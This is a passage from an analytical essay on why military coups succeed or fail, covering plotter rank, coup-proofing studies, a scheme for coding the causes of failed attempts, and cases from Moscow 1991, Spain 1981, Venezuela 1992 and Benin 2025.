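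The lists also differ on recent history. Albrecht and colleagues find that combat officers led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000, a larger share than before. Eschenauer-Engler finds that coups by mid-ranking officers have almost disappeared since the late 1990s, and coups by junior officers since the 1980s. Both findings can be right only if most of those 36 leaders were generals, or colonels at the top of armies without generals. But coups by lower-ranking officers still happen. Damiba was a lieutenant colonel and Traoré a captain when each took power in Burkina Faso in 2022.

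A more serious problem is that a coup's outcome can affect who is listed as its leader. When nobody can clearly identify the leader of a successful coup, Marshall and Marshall name the new ruler. They list Alphonse Alley as leader of the 1967 coup in Benin, although Eschenauer-Engler and Herre attribute it to a major and a captain. Failure can instead leave junior officers listed as leaders. Orbach recounts that the young officers who revolted in Tokyo in 1936 had sympathisers among the generals, who withdrew their support once the revolt stalled. If it had succeeded, a general might well have emerged as its leader, and the lists might have recorded a coup by senior officers.

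This kind of error makes rank look more important than it is, but it probably can't explain most of the gap. The two groups would have the same true success rate only if combat officers had actually led about 104 of the 146 successes credited to elite officers.

Senior officers may also succeed more often because they have more to lose and so wait for better odds. But Albrecht and Eibl argue that elite officers attempt coups when their place in the ruling group is in danger, which would make them accept worse odds. The 76% therefore reflects both the advantages of rank and when senior officers choose to act, in unknown proportions.

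### What rank gives the plotters

The most obvious advantage of rank is command. A chief of staff can give orders that soldiers would normally obey, while a captain who wants help from another unit has to persuade its officers to break the law. Senior plotters may therefore need to let fewer people into the secret, which lowers the risk of exposure. Success rates per attempt leave out plots that are exposed before an attempt, so if the authorities catch junior plotters more often at that stage, the gap between senior and junior plotters is wider per plot than per attempt.

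Koehler and Albrecht (2019) argue in *Revolutions and the Military* that senior officers also have better information about the loyalty of the troops, possible allies among civilian politicians and the attitudes of foreign powers. They can coordinate with the commanders of other large units, whom they meet through their work. They also have direct access to the ruler and can simply tell him that the army will no longer protect him.

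Access can come from a person's job as well as from rank. Claus von Stauffenberg was only a colonel in 1944, but his job brought him into the same room as Hitler.

Singh emphasises the ability to make other officers expect success. A broadcast by the head of the army suggests that the army is behind the coup, whereas one by an unknown captain leaves listeners unsure whether the generals support it. Junior officers have the advantage of commanding soldiers directly and being closer to the weapons, but they still need the rest of the army to give way.

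Koehler and Albrecht studied 77 mass uprisings against authoritarian governments between 1945 and 2014. The armed forces attempted a coup in 22 of them, and all 22 succeeded. That record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 87%, but even that would be remarkably high. Koehler and Albrecht attribute these coups mainly to the military leadership, which had the means to act and a strong interest in preserving the regime.

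The uprising itself must explain some of the success, because the crowds had already weakened the ruler. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre also classify at least one of the 22 coups, in El Salvador in 1979, as the work of mid-ranking officers. The count may also omit attempts that generals quietly abandoned.

### Why planning is hard to measure

Rank is fairly easy to record because newspapers usually print it. None of the lists that record rank also grades the quality of the plan. Albrecht and colleagues intend to add information about the organisation and resources behind each attempt, but plotters with many resources can still use them badly.

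Anyone grading the plans would usually know how the coups had ended. A gap in a plan is easy to see once the government has exploited it, while the same gap in a successful plan looks like a reasonable risk or goes unnoticed. Failed plotters also leave confessions and court records full of mistakes, while successful ones write their own accounts of the coup.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose that a plan's quality has no effect on whether a coup succeeds, that 50 of 100 plans are good, and that half of the good plans and half of the poor ones succeed. A coder who knows the outcomes grades 40% of the good plans that failed as poor, and 40% of the poor plans that succeeded as good. Of the 50 plans now graded good, 35 succeeded, compared with 15 of the 50 graded poor. The coder would report success rates of 70% and 30%. Hindsight alone would have produced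 this gap, which is almost as wide as the one between elite and combat officers.

The quality of a plan is also hard to separate from the rank of the people who make it. Generals have more training and more staff, so they may plan better. They also don't need as good a plan, and one that is good enough for a chief of staff may fail for a major. A simple comparison of good and bad plans would therefore be partly a comparison of ranks.

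### A fair test

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by separating the people who collect the evidence from the people who judge it. One team would write a short account of each plot, covering only what the plotters knew and had decided just before their first overt move, and leaving out names, dates and the outcome. Judges with military experience would grade each plan using questions written in advance, such as whether the plotters had allowed for the loss of secrecy. The judges would also say whether they recognised the case, so that the researchers could check whether leaving out the cases they recognised changed the results.

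A study would then compare plots whose leaders hold the same rank, such as well-planned and badly planned attempts by combat officers, ideally in similar countries. Anderson argues that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one like Chile in 1973, where a coup broke with a democratic tradition.

There have been enough coup attempts for this test to detect a large effect, but not a modest one. If good planning raised combat officers' success rate from 19% to 39%, researchers would need about 77 attempts of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That is 154 of the 286 attempts combat officers have made since 1950, and good evidence may not survive for that many. If good planning raised the rate only from 24% to 34%, researchers would need about 640 attempts in total, more than twice as many as there have been.

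A fair test would also have to include plots that the authorities exposed. Leaving out planners who failed to keep their secret would make planning look less important than it is.

### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a good test of how much rank matters, because its leaders held such high positions. Several Soviet republics were due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would weaken the central government. On 18 August, the plotters sent a delegation to President Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea to ask him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and they kept him there, cut off from the outside world.

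The next morning they announced that Gorbachev was ill and that Vice President Gennady Yanayev had taken over. The committee behind the coup included the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge that all the high-level officers supported it, a slight exaggeration, since the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed it. Even so, few plotters can ever have had formal command of more of the state.

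Tanks entered Moscow, but the committee did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. He went to the Russian parliament building, denounced the coup from the top of a tank, and became the centre of the opposition. Crowds gathered to defend the building.

According to Orbach, who is summarising Singh, Yeltsin's side ran an extensive misinformation campaign that portrayed the committee as decrepit old men whose officers and soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The committee lost confidence, became almost certain that its troops would not obey, and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles. The troops withdrew on 21 August, and Gorbachev was back in Moscow early the next day. The Soviet Union broke up in December.

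Singh argues that the committee lost because people came to believe that it would. This fits the events, since the plotters gave up without a battle. It is less clear that misinformation created the belief. The committee may have doubted its troops because it had good information about them.

Someone who shares Luttwak's view would blame the plan. The committee left Yeltsin, its most dangerous opponent, free to speak, and had no good response when Gorbachev refused to cooperate. This is the simplest explanation, but also the one most vulnerable to hindsight bias. On 17 August an observer might have thought that people who controlled the army, the police and the KGB could safely leave Yeltsin alone.

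Another possibility is that the committee's position was weaker than its members' titles suggested. A defence minister gives orders, but colonels and captains decide whether their men will fire on a crowd. If those officers would have refused, the committee did not control the troops, despite its members' rank. But if we say after every failure by senior plotters that they lacked real authority, no failure can count as evidence against the importance of position.

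Politics may also have mattered more than Singh allows. Russians had elected Yeltsin only two months earlier, and some soldiers may have refused to act against him because they thought he was in the right, regardless of who they expected to win.

The explanations disagree about what would have happened if the committee had gone ahead with the attack. If the soldiers had obeyed, the committee would probably have taken the building, which would mean it failed through lack of nerve or poor planning. If they had refused, no plan that relied on them could have worked. The committee cancelled the attack, so the soldiers never had to decide whether to obey. The case does show that plotters in the highest positions can fail, but about a quarter of coups by elite officers fail anyway.

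### What a success rate can hide

An estimate of a particular group's chance of success should start from the plotters' position rather than from 50%. A reasonable starting figure is 65% to 75% for political insiders at the top of the army and 30% to 35% for officers outside that circle. Like the 50% figure, these apply only to attempts made at times the plotters chose.

Neither figure shows how much a better plan would improve the odds. Suppose planning made no difference, and each of the 286 attempts by combat officers had a 29% chance of success. We would expect about 83 successes. We would also see 83 successes if 83 of the plans were good enough to guarantee success and the other 203 were hopeless. Plotters who always planned well would succeed 29% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

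## Measuring what the government's defences contribute

A good plan helps most against a government that has not prepared for a coup, but many governments have prepared. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) defines its title term as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Later researchers have tried to measure whether those actions work. If they do, some of the coups in the record failed because of the government's defences.

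### How rulers protect themselves

Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. By his count, Arab states had 55 coup attempts between 1949 and 1980, half of them successful, and Syria had 15 successful coups by 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein took power in Iraq in 1979. Both still ruled when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

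He describes five measures that the three regimes shared. One was to give the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion. Saddam relied on relatives and men from his home town, Tikrit, while Asad relied on his fellow Alawites, a religious minority of about 12% of Syrians.

All three regimes also counterbalanced the regular army with a second one. Quinlivan argues that this second army must be able to fight disloyal units near the capital and must answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command, but need not be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia based its regular army near the borders and stationed much of its National Guard between those bases and the capital.

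The third measure was to have several security agencies watch the army and one another. Iraq's rulers learned the value of this in June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, then the regime's only security chief, nearly overthrew them.

The fourth measure, technical training for regular officers, makes the army more capable, which could hurt the ruler, but Quinlivan argues that it also shows officers how many units they would need to beat the second army. Plotters would have to recruit more people and send more messages, which makes exposure more likely, as the formula for person-months predicts.

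The fifth measure was money. Saudi Arabia and Iraq funded their security forces with oil revenue, while Syria rewarded its officials with profits from import licences and smuggling. Many rulers also move commanders between posts so that none builds a personal following, though Quinlivan doesn't list rotation as a separate measure.

These cases can't show how well coup-proofing works. Quinlivan treats the survival of the three regimes as proof of its success, but other regimes may have taken the same measures and fallen. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers time, but that the risk of a coup remains high even for those who stay in power for decades.

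### Preventing attempts and defeating them

The same measure can discourage a plot and also help to defeat it once soldiers move:

| Measure | Before an attempt | Once soldiers are moving |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | Fewer officers in important posts will join a plot | Units near the ruler are more likely to defend him |
| Parallel forces | Plotters expect a fight | The guard fights, and the delay gives other units time to side with the ruler |
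| Overlapping security agencies | Somebody is more likely to report the plot | Little effect |
| Rotation of commanders | Officers have less time to recruit | Soldiers feel less loyalty to a rebel commander |
| Higher pay | Officers have more to lose | Little effect |

Only the effects in the right-hand column can directly lower the success rate of attempts. If a ruler's agencies broke up every plot before it became an attempt, a list of attempts would not show that his defences had worked.

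How well a measure prevents coup attempts also depends on the rank of the potential plotters. In their data on the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl find that counterbalancing and larger defence budgets do more to prevent coups by elite officers, while social spending does more to prevent those by lower-ranking officers.

Researchers have tested counterbalancing more directly than any other defence. The results are also evidence on whether plotters wait until their chance of success reaches a fixed level. If they do, stronger defences should lead to fewer attempts rather than a lower success rate.

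### De Bruin's evidence on counterbalancing

Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) combines sixteen case studies with data she compiled on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with other security forces, but those rulers did not face fewer attempts. An attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new security force.

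In the Hamilton College interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that counterbalancing "doesn't stop soldiers from trying to seize power" and can provoke them. Differences in military strength probably do not explain her main finding. *Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book, reports that she found only weak correlations between military strength and either counterbalancing or coup success.

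The kind of force matters too. New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's four detailed cases only partly fit this pattern. Cuba and Sierra Leone set up paramilitary police and their rulers survived, while Mali set up a popular militia and soldiers overthrew its president in 1968. But soldiers also overthrew Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966, after he had created a presidential guard. Guards may provoke officers less often than militias do, or the data may contain too few new guards to reveal the effect.

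Rulers who expect a coup are more likely to create a new force, and they are also more likely to face a coup whether or not they create one. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule out this explanation for the rise in attempts.

The same problem probably strengthens De Bruin's finding about success rates. If the most vulnerable rulers build the most defences, attempts against them should succeed more often than average. She finds that they succeed less often, so the true effect of counterbalancing may be larger than her estimate. There is also a bias in the other direction. Creating a rival force angers the army, and some weak rulers fall before the force is ready, so the rulers who end up with established guards may have been stronger to begin with.

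Part of the lower success rate in her results may come from who attempts a coup, rather than from how well a new force fights. The number of attempts held steady while the success rate fell, which looks like evidence against the idea that plotters wait for a fixed chance of success. But a new force might deter some plotters and provoke others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of countries would see ten attempts with a 50% chance each. A new force deters three of them, but provokes three others by officers who fear for their careers and accept a 20% chance. The expected success rate across the ten attempts falls from 50% to 41%, although the force has not changed the odds of any particular attempt.

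### Why some soldiers resist

Counterbalancing could defeat coups by making coordination harder. Officers of separate forces rarely meet and attract suspicion when they do, so plotters may have to announce the coup without knowing whether the other force will back them. It could also give some soldiers a reason to fight the plotters. A guard that owes its position to the ruler has reason to fear that new rulers will disband it, since the old ruler might use it to return to power. The plotters can promise to keep it, but nothing compels them to honour the promise once in charge.

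De Bruin compared the effects of resistance and obstacles to coordination in twelve failed coup attempts and four successful ones, and found resistance far more important. Four successes in sixteen attempts is poor evidence of the success rate against counterbalanced regimes. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

The distinction affects how we classify failed coups. If counterbalancing worked mainly by keeping willing officers from talking to each other, the failures it caused would be miscoordination, and plotters who communicated better might have avoided them. If it works mainly by creating soldiers who won't give way, most of those failures are due to defender strength. In the game of the two garrison commanders, such a soldier is like an officer who would rather fight than serve the plotters, whatever he expects the other commander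 to do.

Emily VanMeter, who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge, thinks other motives may also matter, such as guard members' personal bonds with the ruler or with other units. A guard that fought out of loyalty would look similar from outside to one that fought for its jobs. Both would add to the defenders' strength, but a guard that cared only about its jobs might change sides if it came to trust the plotters' promise.

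### Capturing the ruler

Books on coups usually say that plotters need to capture the leader, but until recently nobody had tested this across many countries. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, recorded what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Coups were significantly more likely to succeed if the plotters captured the leader, and they were less likely to capture the leader if the regime already had a presidential guard.

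An invented example shows how the two findings combine. Suppose that plotters capture 60% of leaders who have no such guard and 40% of those who have one, and that coups succeed 70% of the time when plotters capture the leader and 30% when they don't. The guard then lowers the success rate from 54% to 46%.

That calculation assumes that capturing the leader causes the coup to succeed. The causation may partly run the other way, because a president whose soldiers have deserted him is both easy to capture and likely to lose power. Capture also doesn't guarantee success. The Soviet plotters held Gorbachev in 1991 and the Venezuelan officers held Chávez in 2002, and both coups failed within days.

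A leader's escape can also be due to defender strength, if his guard held off the attackers, or to an execution error, if they went to the wrong place or arrived too late. The commandos missed Erdoğan in Marmaris mainly because of an execution error, although the leak was partly responsible.

Forces meant to protect a ruler can also threaten him. In July 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and its commander, General Tchiani, has ruled the country since. In Syria in 1984, while recovering from an illness, President Asad came to suspect his brother Rifaat, whose Defence Companies were the largest force in Damascus. Other parallel forces, loyal to Asad, moved into the capital to oppose Rifaat, and Quinlivan describes a standoff of about a month that ended only when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority.

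### Why protected regimes can look weak

By contrast, in the preferred version of Baker and colleagues' global-game model, more coup-proofing is associated with weaker regimes. The coefficient is −0.112, with a standard error of 0.043, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to −0.03. Their measure of coup-proofing follows Quinlivan's account and is therefore broader than counterbalancing.

By this estimate, the share of potential participants needed to topple a regime is about seven percentage points lower when its coup-proofing score is one standard deviation higher. When Baker and colleagues simulated raising every country's score by one standard deviation, failures fell from 225 to 198 and successes rose from 173 to 200. One sentence in the paper attributes the extra successes to "greater underlying strength", but given these results it should say "weaker". Baker and colleagues put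 the uncertainty at about four successes either way, which leaves out the uncertainty in the coefficient. Scaling the result to the ends of the coefficient's interval gives roughly 180 to 220 successes.

Baker and colleagues suggest that this result arises because governments in greater danger adopt more coup-proofing, which makes it "a symptom", and not because coup-proofing helps plotters. *Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) reviews research that supports their explanation, showing that vulnerable leaders are more likely to set up rival forces that counterbalance each other.

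A made-up example shows how badly this can distort a simple comparison. Suppose that a guard always lowers the chance of a successful coup by 15 percentage points, and that threatened rulers are four times as likely to have one:

| Ruler | Attempts with a guard | Success rate with a guard | Attempts without a guard | Success rate without a guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 40 | 55% | 10 | 70% |
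| Secure | 10 | 25% | 40 | 40% |
| All | 50 | 49% | 50 | 46% |

The guard helps both kinds of ruler, yet coups succeed slightly more often against rulers who have one. Baker and colleagues' raw data show a similar pattern. The average coup-proofing score was 1.72 before successful coups and 1.67 before failed ones. That difference is about 7% of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance.

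They use the previous year's score so that a coup can't affect the score used to explain it. This doesn't solve the problem, because a ruler may be in danger for many years, and that danger would lead to both more coup-proofing and more successful coups.

Their estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. The simple version of the model, which uses only whether coups happened and succeeded, gives a coefficient of −0.178 with a standard error of 0.110. If coup-proofing had no relation to regime strength, an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up about 11% of the time. The relationship is clearly significant in the full model, which relies on the doubtful labels for "weak" and "strong" coups. It is also significant in a simple version that controls for protests, but that version drops more than a third of the country-years.

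When Baker and colleagues let coup-proofing affect attempts as well as outcomes, they estimate that its effect on attempts is close to zero (−0.013, with a standard error of 0.043). For a country with the average yearly coup risk of 7.8%, a one standard deviation rise in coup-proofing could therefore leave the risk anywhere between about 6.9% and 8.5%. This agrees with De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing doesn't reduce the number of attempts. But vulnerable rulers use more coup-proofing, which could hide a real reduction in both studies.

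### What the defences cost

Coup-proofing weakens the army against every other enemy. If it didn't, every ruler would presumably adopt as much of it as possible, and researchers could learn little from comparing countries. Quinlivan's clearest example is the 1973 war with Israel. Egypt and Syria had both just received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to divisions it held in reserve and to the guards that protected the regime, so it made its first assault without its best equipment. Syria's Republican Guard then seems to have lost many of its tanks in a separate attack on the third day.

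Separate chains of command also make it harder for forces to work together. Iraq's chief of staff during the 1990 invasion of Kuwait later said that the Republican Guard had carried it out without his knowledge.

A guard that becomes good at fighting wars can become less useful for protecting the regime. During its war with Iran, Iraq expanded the Republican Guard from one brigade to 28. It could no longer fill the guard with men from Tikrit, so it recruited much more widely. After the Gulf War it formed a Special Republican Guard, whose tasks included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

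De Bruin also finds that counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to lead to civil war, though they seldom do. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war. Guards are useful because they have reason to resist a coup, but for the same reason they may go on resisting after the plotters have taken the palace.

Powell argues that coup-proofing affects the risk of civil conflict mainly when the ruler also fears a coup, because he is then reluctant to send his most trusted forces away from the capital to fight rebels. The later history of Iraq and Syria fits the idea that coup-proofing protects rulers from coups but leaves them more exposed to other threats. A US-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003 and rebels drove out Asad's son Bashar in December 2024, but neither Saddam nor the Asad family lost power in a coup.

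### How many failures the defences explain

De Bruin's results support the view that defences cause some failures. How many depends on how often plotters meet a counterweight and how much it lowers their chances. If s is the share of attempts that meet one, d the drop in the success rate it causes, and f the overall failure rate, then the share of failures due to counterbalancing is s·d/f. With f at 50%, the results are:

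| Drop in the success rate | Half of attempts meet a counterweight | 80% of attempts meet one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% of failures | 16% of failures |
| 20 points | 20% | 32% |
| 30 points | 30% | 48% |

These inputs are illustrative. Baker and colleagues' estimate can't replace them because it would give a negative share, which would mean that rulers' defences had prevented coups from failing.

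The table also leaves out most of what defenders do. The regular army can defeat a coup in a country with no counterweight, as the Japanese army did in 1936 after the emperor gave his order. Defender strength could therefore account for many more failures than counterbalancing does, and comparing rulers with and without guards does not put an upper limit on how many.

Some attempts that a guard defeated might also have succeeded if the plotters had made no mistakes. The guard may have won only because the plotters arrived late or brought too few men, so the failure had two causes. A regression counts such an attempt the same way as one that no plan could have saved.

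## Sorting failures by cause

To separate failures caused by the plotters' mistakes from those caused by strong government defences, someone has to read about each failed attempt and code it, which means assigning it to categories under written rules.

### Coding one attempt

The coder starts with a timeline of what each side did and knew, leaving out anybody's explanation of why the attempt failed. She then marks every cause that the timeline supports:

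| Cause | When to mark it |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The authorities learned of the plot early enough to act on it |
| Execution error | The plotters did something that competent officers with the same information would have avoided |
| Miscoordination | Enough officers were willing to join, but they did not act together |
| Defender strength | The government's side defeated a competent move |
| Outside intervention | A foreign government helped the defenders |
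| Chance | Something happened that neither side caused or could have foreseen, such as fog at an airport |

Outside intervention can be much smaller than an invasion. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia survived a coup attempt while abroad partly because he had access to communications equipment in Liberia (Laqueur 1984, *The Soviet Union and the Third World*). In Libya in 1980, Gaddafi needed East German military advisers to crush a revolt by an air force unit at Tobruk (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, *The Rush To Personalize*).

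Most failures will have several marks, and a mark shows only that a cause was present. Laqueur's study complains that lists of plotters' motives explain "everything in general, but nothing in particular". A list of causes has the same weakness if a coder can tick nearly all of them every time. She therefore asks two questions about each failure:

1. Would the same force, acting without the error, have won?
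2. Would the same plan have won against a weaker defence?

In the first question, "the error" can be a mistake, a leak or a failure to act together, and she asks about each separately. In the second question, the defence includes any foreign help.

Both questions need a limit on how much she may change, because almost any force would win if its leaders could foresee everything, and any plan would beat a government with no defence. For the first question, she replaces the error with what a competent officer with the same men and information would probably have done. For the second, she removes one named part of the defence, such as the presidential guard, and leaves the rest in place. If she has marked chance as a cause, she also asks whether the attempt would have won without the accident.

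In April 1970, for example, Colonel Octave Cayard used three Coast Guard cutters to shell the palace of Haiti's president, François Duvalier. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* describes how he failed to start a wider rebellion and sailed to the US base at Guantánamo with 118 crewmen. The answer to the first question is almost certainly no, because three small ships can't capture a capital, however well their crews fight. The answer to the second depends on whether the army would have joined the revolt if Duvalier had not had his private militia, the Tonton Macoutes.

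### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Suppose that coders have applied the two questions to 100 failures, with these invented results:

| What would have turned the failure into a success | Failures |
|---|---|
| Better execution only | 20 |
| A weaker defence only | 30 |
| Either one | 50 |

Better execution would have reversed 70 of the 100 failures, and a weaker defence would have reversed 80. These shares add up to 150% because 50 failures count towards both. In those 50, the plotters made a mistake and faced a defence strong enough to exploit it, so either better execution or a weaker defence would have let them win.

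A dataset that allowed only one cause per failure would hide this. A coder who blamed the plotters whenever both causes applied would report that execution caused 70% of the failures. One who credited the defenders in those cases would report 20%, even if the two coders agreed about every event. The 70% figure is the right one for estimating how many failures better execution could have prevented.

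The shares can also add up to less than 100%, because some plotters needed both better execution and a weaker defence to win. Haiti in 1989 may be an example. According to the same appendix, four officers kidnapped Haiti's ruler, Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his presidential guard rescued him. The attempt collapsed when General Hérard Abraham refused the rebels' offer of the presidency. A coder who thinks either the rescue or the refusal alone would have defeated the coup must answer no to both questions, because removing one setback would have left the other.

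Suppose there were 100 failed coups. Better execution was the only change that would have made 15 of them succeed, and a weaker defence was the only one that would have worked for 20. Either change would have been enough for another 20, and neither would have been enough alone for the remaining 45. Execution would then explain 35% of the failures and defence 40%, with the 20 that either change could have reversed counted in both.

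Researchers should therefore publish the whole table, not just the two totals. If we know only that execution explains 70% of failures and defence 80%, the share that either change alone would have reversed could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If it is 70%, then 20% of failures would have happened despite either change.

### What researchers have classified

No published dataset appears to record why each coup attempt failed. Scholars have mostly studied why coups happen and what follows from them. They typically neglect the failures, according to the War on the Rocks review of Singh's book.

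The political scientist Harvey Kebschull's article *Operation "Just Missed"* (1994) was an early exception, drawing lessons from failed attempts. These lessons can suggest which causes to look for, but none of the main lists of coups has since added a variable based on them.

Laqueur's study, written for the US Defense Department, includes a survey of military coups from 1969 to 1983 and why they succeeded or failed. Laqueur argues that statistical indicators can't explain a coup, because it results directly from the decisions of people willing to risk their lives. He recommends looking instead at the plotters' will, capability and opportunity, and at public opinion and the international situation. This is an argument for reading cases one at a time, although it concerns why coups happen, not why they fail.

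Newer datasets code facts related to why coups fail. Albrecht and colleagues record who led each attempt, and Matthews records whether the plotters captured the leader. Not capturing the leader comes closest to a cause of failure, but a leader can escape for several reasons. Timoneda and colleagues study what dictators do after surviving a coup.

The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* is the best model for coding causes, although it codes something else. Its coders re-examined the failed attempts in Powell and Thyne's list and judged whether each one, had it succeeded, would have replaced the whole regime or only its leader. Like coding causes, this requires judging what would have happened if events had gone differently. To help with this, they first recorded facts that are easier to check, such as whether the plotters were junior officers or relatives of the ruler. They then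 wrote a short description of each event and the reason for their decision, so a reader who disagrees can see where.

### Spain, February 1981

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 members of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarised police, into the lower house of parliament during a vote on a new prime minister. They held the deputies and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets, but most other regional commanders waited. King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief, spent the evening telephoning them, and shortly after 1 a.m. he condemned the coup on television. Milans withdrew his tanks before morning, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

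One coding is defender strength. The king had few troops at hand, but commanders who might have joined the coup obeyed him.

Another explanation is miscoordination, because the plotters wanted different things. General Alfonso Armada, a former senior aide to the king, went to the parliament that night and offered to lead a government drawn from several parties. Tejero wanted military rule and refused to let him propose this to the deputies. If Tejero had agreed, Armada might have persuaded the frightened deputies to accept him, and the king would then have faced a new government instead of a mutiny.

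The third coding is execution error, because the plotters left the king free to telephone and broadcast, and the soldiers who occupied the state television headquarters that evening soon left. But leaving the king free was a weakness of the plan. The plotters had told other officers that he approved of the coup, and arresting him would have proved that he didn't. Competent officers with the same plan would probably have left him alone too.

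If the king had stayed silent, several commanders would probably have followed Milans and changed the outcome. A deal between Tejero and Armada is less likely to have changed it. The deal would have removed the clearest error, but it would still have needed the king's consent, which he had refused all evening.

### Venezuela, February 1992

Hugo Chávez and other lieutenant colonels rebelled on the night of 3 February 1992. Their units took Maracaibo, Venezuela's second-largest city, but in Caracas they failed to capture President Carlos Andrés Pérez, who had just flown home from abroad. He escaped from the presidential palace and spoke on television. The next day Chávez surrendered and told the other rebels on television to lay down their arms.

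This failure could plausibly be coded as exposure, since a captain had informed on the plot beforehand and the defence minister went to meet Pérez at the airport. It could also be coded as execution error, because Pérez escaped the rebels twice in one night and Chávez had poor contact with his other units. Singh's explanation, that the plotters' message was garbled, supports coding it as miscoordination.

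The argument for defender strength is weaker here than in Spain. Pérez had introduced austerity measures in 1989, and protests had since become daily in the main cities. Military pay had fallen sharply in real terms, and even legislators from his own party were attacking his policies. Some observers were more surprised that the coups failed than that they were attempted.

A second group of officers attempted a coup in November 1992 and also failed. Norden's *Democracy and Military Control in Venezuela* describes important sectors of the armed forces taking up arms twice that year. Two failures under different leaders suggest a common cause on the government's side, but the second attempt faced a better-prepared defence because the first had warned the government and many of the officers most willing to rebel were already in prison.

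A coder could reasonably answer yes to both questions. The rebels already held Maracaibo, and capturing Pérez might have brought over other garrisons. The same plan might also have worked against a government with no warning. The main reason to doubt the first answer is that the 2002 coup failed even though the plotters captured the president, by then Chávez himself.

### Benin, December 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers calling themselves the Military Committee for Refoundation announced on Benin's national television that they had deposed President Talon. Vanguard's *Benin jails around 30 people, mostly soldiers, over foiled coup attempt* (2025) reports that loyal army units quickly defeated them with help from the Nigerian air force and French special forces. Several people died, and the alleged leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, escaped.

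Defender strength may be a better code for this failure than outside intervention, the obvious choice. If the loyal units would have won anyway, foreign help only shortened the fight. To decide, a coder would need to know what each side controlled in the hour before the foreign forces acted. If the plotters had already lost the television station by then, the help probably changed little.

A coder could also mark an execution error, because the plotters announced Talon's fall without having captured him. That error may have led to the intervention. Laqueur argues that foreign governments can defend an intervention more easily when the existing government has asked for it. If Nigeria and France acted because Talon was free to ask, capturing him might have kept them out.

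Some evidence points to miscoordination. Benin Web TV (2026) reports the trial of a lieutenant colonel who wrote "Congratulations Mr. President" at about 9 a.m. that day in a WhatsApp group that included Tigri and several other officers. He told the court that he had failed to reach two generals by phone, seen an armoured vehicle in his street and concluded that the coup had succeeded. He said he panicked and tried to look neutral because Tigri considered him a Talon loyalist.

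If he told the truth, he sided with the apparent winner despite having reason to fear him, as Singh's account predicts. But a message provides no troops, and Tigri also seems to have been looking for support after the coup had begun. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bénin : la Criet juge quatre prévenus dans le dossier du coup d’État* (2026), a man who had known Tigri since childhood testified that he did nothing when Tigri asked for his backing on the day of the coup.

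These two men can't tell us how many officers would have joined if the confusion had lasted longer, so the answer to the first question is uncertain. The answer to the second is probably yes if the coder removes both the loyal units near the capital and the foreign forces, but much less clear if she removes only the foreign forces.

### Adding up uncertain answers

Instead of forcing each answer into yes or no, the coder can give it a probability and average the results. Rough judgements for these three attempts might look like this:

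| Attempt | Chance of winning without the error | Chance of winning against a weaker defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1981 | 20% | 80% |
| Venezuela, 1992 | 50% | 70% |
| Benin, 2025 | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 33% | 70% |

Someone who thought the quarrel between Tejero and Armada was decisive might put Spain's first figure at 60%, which alone would raise the average from 33% to 47%. Three attempts are far too few to estimate the shares for all failures, and these three are among the best known or most recent, not a random sample.

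### Hindsight

Coders who know that a coup attempt failed are prone to the same hindsight bias as anyone who grades its plan afterwards. They can check how much this matters by also looking for mistakes in successful coups.

Suppose coders find a serious error in 70 of 100 failed coups and in 60 of 100 successful ones. Then 46% of the 130 attempts with an error succeeded, compared with 57% of the 70 attempts without one. If all 200 attempts had been free of serious errors and had succeeded at the higher rate, there would have been about 114 successes instead of 100. The errors would therefore account for about 14 of the 100 failures, even though 70 of those failures contained one.

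If only 20 of the successes had contained an error, the same calculation would give about 45 extra successes. The calculation assumes that plotters who made errors were otherwise like those who didn't, which is doubtful, since junior officers probably make more errors and also have weaker positions. Even so, we can learn little from a list of errors in failed coups until we know how common the same errors are in successful ones.

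### Trial testimony

Defendants describe a coup in whatever way is most likely to help them, and this can bias the coding in either direction.

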